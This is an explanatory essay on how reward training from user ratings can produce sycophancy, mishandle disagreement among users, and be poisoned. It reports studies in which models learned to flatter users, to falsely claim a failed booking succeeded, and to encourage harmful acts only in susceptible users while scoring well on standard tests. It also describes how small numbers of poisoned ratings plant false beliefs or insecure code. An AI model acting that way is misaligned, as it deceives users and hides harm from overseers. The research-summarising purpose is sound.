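Changes that are harmless one at a time can easily do harm together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 0.5 higher than a flattering answer, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2. With any one of them, the correction still leads by 0.3. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before it combines them, so it also depends on its tests of the combined model. They produced these results:

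| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions | Generally good, but none of the tests for release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Like Cursor's tests of Composer, they partly measured the same kind of reaction that training rewarded, so a flattering model would do well in both training and testing. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on what users liked or on questions written in advance.

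Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised version of training that they analyse, the probability of each answer changes in proportion to

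exp(β × reward)

where β is larger the harder the developer trains for reward. Say a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. If all the agreeing answers earn one reward and all the correcting answers another, the share that agree after training is as follows:

| Reward for agreeing, compared with correcting | Share that agree, light training (β = 1) | Share that agree, heavy training (β = 4) |
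|---|---|---|
| 0.5 higher | 29% | 65% |
| Equal | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 lower | 13% | 3% |

The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward model scores higher. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

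Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that ratings are more biased towards agreement when the person who asked the question rates the answer. A user who holds a false belief will often prefer an answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater may not hold that belief. Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from the person who asked.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the first row of the table, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the share at 20%, the same as before training. The developer would need software that reliably recognises both false beliefs and agreement with them. Agreement can be subtle, and an imperfect detector would encourage reward hacking.

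### Treating susceptible users differently

A model can also learn to please a few users in ways that harm them while treating everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in an early experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

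In one scenario, the model tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, it acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them all. When only 2% did, and the model had some background on each person, it learned to encourage that 2% and give the others appropriate advice. The background described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when it had other clues.

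This behaviour is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of missing the susceptible users entirely.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, barely changed the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They had more success when a second model removed harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, though, the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch.

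The researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Real users may also be harder to exploit. But some do reward harmful output. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o describe a general change in the model's behaviour, so they support the concern about user ratings but do not confirm that models target particular users.

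### What a pooled rating measures when people disagree

Combining ratings can also produce a poor result when every user rates honestly and sensibly, because users want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined the usual method, which fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. They proved that the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average win rate. If p(a, b) is the share of users who prefer answer a to answer b, then

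Borda count of a = the average of p(a, b) over all the answers b

The reward model predicts each p(a, b) from the difference between the two answers' scores. Fitting raises the score of an answer that wins more often than predicted and lowers the score of one that wins less often. Apart from small adjustments, fitting stops when every answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the answers by their win rates.

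As an invented example, a user tells ChatGPT about a plan to give up a steady job and sell paintings. A frank answer sets out the risks, a warm answer praises the plan and mentions the risks briefly, and a flattering answer only praises it. The users who compare these answers fall into three groups:

| What the group wants | Share of users | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the risks | 40% | Frank, warm, flattering |
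| Encouragement | 45% | Warm, flattering, frank |
| A clear verdict | 15% | Frank, flattering, warm |

The frank answer beats each of the others by 55% to 45%. The warm answer loses to the frank one but beats the flattering one by 85% to 15%. The average win rates are therefore 65% for the warm answer, 55% for the frank one and 30% for the flattering one. The reward model scores the warm answer highest, and training moves ChatGPT towards it, although most users prefer the frank answer to the warm one.

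The fitted reward model also gets the individual comparisons wrong:

| Comparison | Real share who prefer the first | Share that the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Frank or warm | 55% | 43% |
| Warm or flattering | 85% | 73% |
| Frank or flattering | 55% | 67% |

More ratings would not correct these predictions, because one score per answer cannot reproduce all three real figures. The outcome also depends on which answers people compare. The warm answer leads because it beats the flattering one, which is nobody's first choice, by a wide margin. If the developer had left out the flattering answer, the frank one would have come first.

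The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that standard fitting can rank an answer above one that every voter prefers to it if the reward model is more limited and must score answers by a weighted sum of their features. The Borda theorem also applies to comparisons, not thumbs ratings of single answers. Neither kind of rating records how much the choice matters to the person making it.

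Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose that reading about it lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 1 unit each and raises it for the other 20% by 50. Mentioning the grant is worth 9.2 units per user on average, but 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves it out, so training removes it. They proved that no method can always work out the average benefit from comparisons alone. But when people differ only through random noise that affects every answer alike, the average win rate ranks the answers correctly by average benefit.

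### Other ways to combine ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people disagree about the answer or rated it by different standards. The researchers tried this on a public dataset in which some comparisons showed which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without labeling the two kinds for the reward model. They then tested it on prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for a model that predicted ranges and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. The second model was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. Judging by the bottom of the range can also rule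 out an answer that a few people strongly dislike, even if it is the best one for everybody else.

A developer can instead choose a voting rule deliberately. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a rule that picks the answer most people prefer when it is compared with each of the others in turn. In the painting example, that is the frank answer. Sometimes no such answer exists, because a majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. The rule then picks at random, with probabilities chosen so that no answer would beat the random pick more than half the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the chance of such a circle somewhere among the answers rises quickly towards 100% as the number of raters grows.

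*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares training methods by how far users' average satisfaction can fall short of the best possible in the worst case. It measures this by dividing the highest average any model could achieve by the trained model's average. For Nash learning, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival, the worst-case ratio is at most about half that of standard training. The gap between the two methods can become much larger when the developer limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, as developers usually do.

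These methods have to predict the result of each comparison separately instead of giving each answer one score, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Majority voting also doesn't help the students who need the grant, since 80% of users vote against mentioning it. Standard training may not always need replacing. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that it respects majorities if only one person labels each pair. But that person's label is then the only vote on the pair, and it may not match what most users want.

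Separate reward models for different groups would let the chatbot tell low-income students about the grant and leave it out for others, but the developer would have to know which group each rating came from. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous ratings are not enough to learn even the average reward across types of user, and its method needs ratings of every item from every type. Collecting enough ratings from small groups is expensive. If each group must supply 10,000 ratings and one group makes up 1% of users, a developer that collects ratings at random needs about a million. The developer also has to store sensitive facts, such as users' incomes. A separate reward model for people who like flattery would also train the chatbot to flatter them, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage susceptible users.

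*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) suggests a compromise in which each group influences the model in proportion to its size. In the painting example, ChatGPT might give the frank answer 55% of the time and the warm one 45%. That is fairer to the minority, but many users would get the answer they had voted against.

### Asking the public about the rules

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and said it was exploring ways to collect "broader, democratic feedback". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August 2025, OpenAI published a larger exercise about the rules in its Model Spec.

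OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the method:

1. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English.
2. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices.
3. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
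4. Where the two rankings differed most, researchers and AI systems drafted changes to the Model Spec that might account for the difference.
5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the drafts and decided which to adopt.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

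LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content on any topic for a general audience. Many participants also wanted to allow more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed that decision until it had done more research and product development.

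This approach avoids some of the problems with thumbs ratings. Participants gave reasons, and staff could consider harms that no single conversation would reveal, such as mass political persuasion. But the company made the final decisions and did not ask participants whether its drafted changes matched what they had meant. It also focused on preferences that most participants shared, so it could still overlook a minority with a strong interest, like the students who need the grant. The 80% figure depends partly on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Model Spec, which the model's earlier training on human preferences may have influenced.

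OpenAI later released the participants' opinions as a dataset called CoVal, along with criteria, based on what they wrote, for judging answers. OpenAI warns that the criteria can be incomplete or ambiguous and do not perfectly represent what everyone wants. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### Ratings from people who want to change the model

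The raters so far have been honest, but Borda count gives them a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the painting example, the users who want information about the risks could falsely claim to prefer the flattering answer to the warm one. If slightly more than half of them did so, the warm answer's average win rate would fall below 55% and the frank answer, their first choice, would win.

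An attacker can go further and use ratings to teach a model something false or dangerous, which is called poisoning. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied what an ordinary user could achieve with only prompts and ratings. They trained small open models, with about seven billion parameters, on mixtures of normal and poisoned ratings. In one test, a model chose between a true and a false statement about financial news. It chose the false one 34% of the time before training. After training with 100 poisoned ratings, few enough for one person to submit, among 10,000 normal ones, it did so 73% of the time.

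The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total, so adding normal ratings gave little protection. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the normal ones concern other subjects and do not counteract them. The poisoning barely changed the model's scores on a general knowledge test, so that test would not have revealed it.

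The attack was less effective when the model wrote answers in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, false claims appeared in only 16% of its answers. But with 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its answers to programming tasks. The model could already write that code, and Hillel and colleagues think that strengthening a model's existing tendency is easier than overriding facts it has learned. They did not test a commercial system, whose developer may filter ratings or combine them with other rewards, so the results don't show how many ratings it would take to change ChatGPT.

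Attackers can also plant false claims in public online discussions, which developers may later collect as training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that further training to follow instructions removed much of the effect of these claims, especially in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Developers usually train on ratings after this instruction training, so they cannot count on it to remove the effect of poisoned ratings.

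A developer can limit how many ratings it uses from each account, though an attacker may open more accounts. It can also combine ratings so that extreme ones have less influence. Suppose five people say how blunt a model should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The average and the median (the middle answer) are both 50. If the last person says 100 instead of 70, the average rises to 56, but the median is still 50.

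*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models. It shows that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method. Its alternative is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median. Under certain assumptions, raters then gain little by lying, and the result still approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. Without such assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to lie can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction with k raters. The median method also needs many ratings from each person, which a casual ChatGPT user is unlikely to give.

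*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees about how much damage an attacker could do to a system that keeps learning while the attacker adapts to it, and tests them on a simple reward model for helpfulness. A developer could use such a guarantee to work out how many suspicious ratings it can tolerate before it has to stop training and investigate.

Removing suspicious ratings before training is simpler, but a group of attackers can look like a genuine minority in the data. In the college example, a filter that discarded ratings because they differed from the majority's would discard the ratings of students who need the grant. The developer could avoid this by asking some of the people who gave unusual ratings to explain them, though this would take more of their time.
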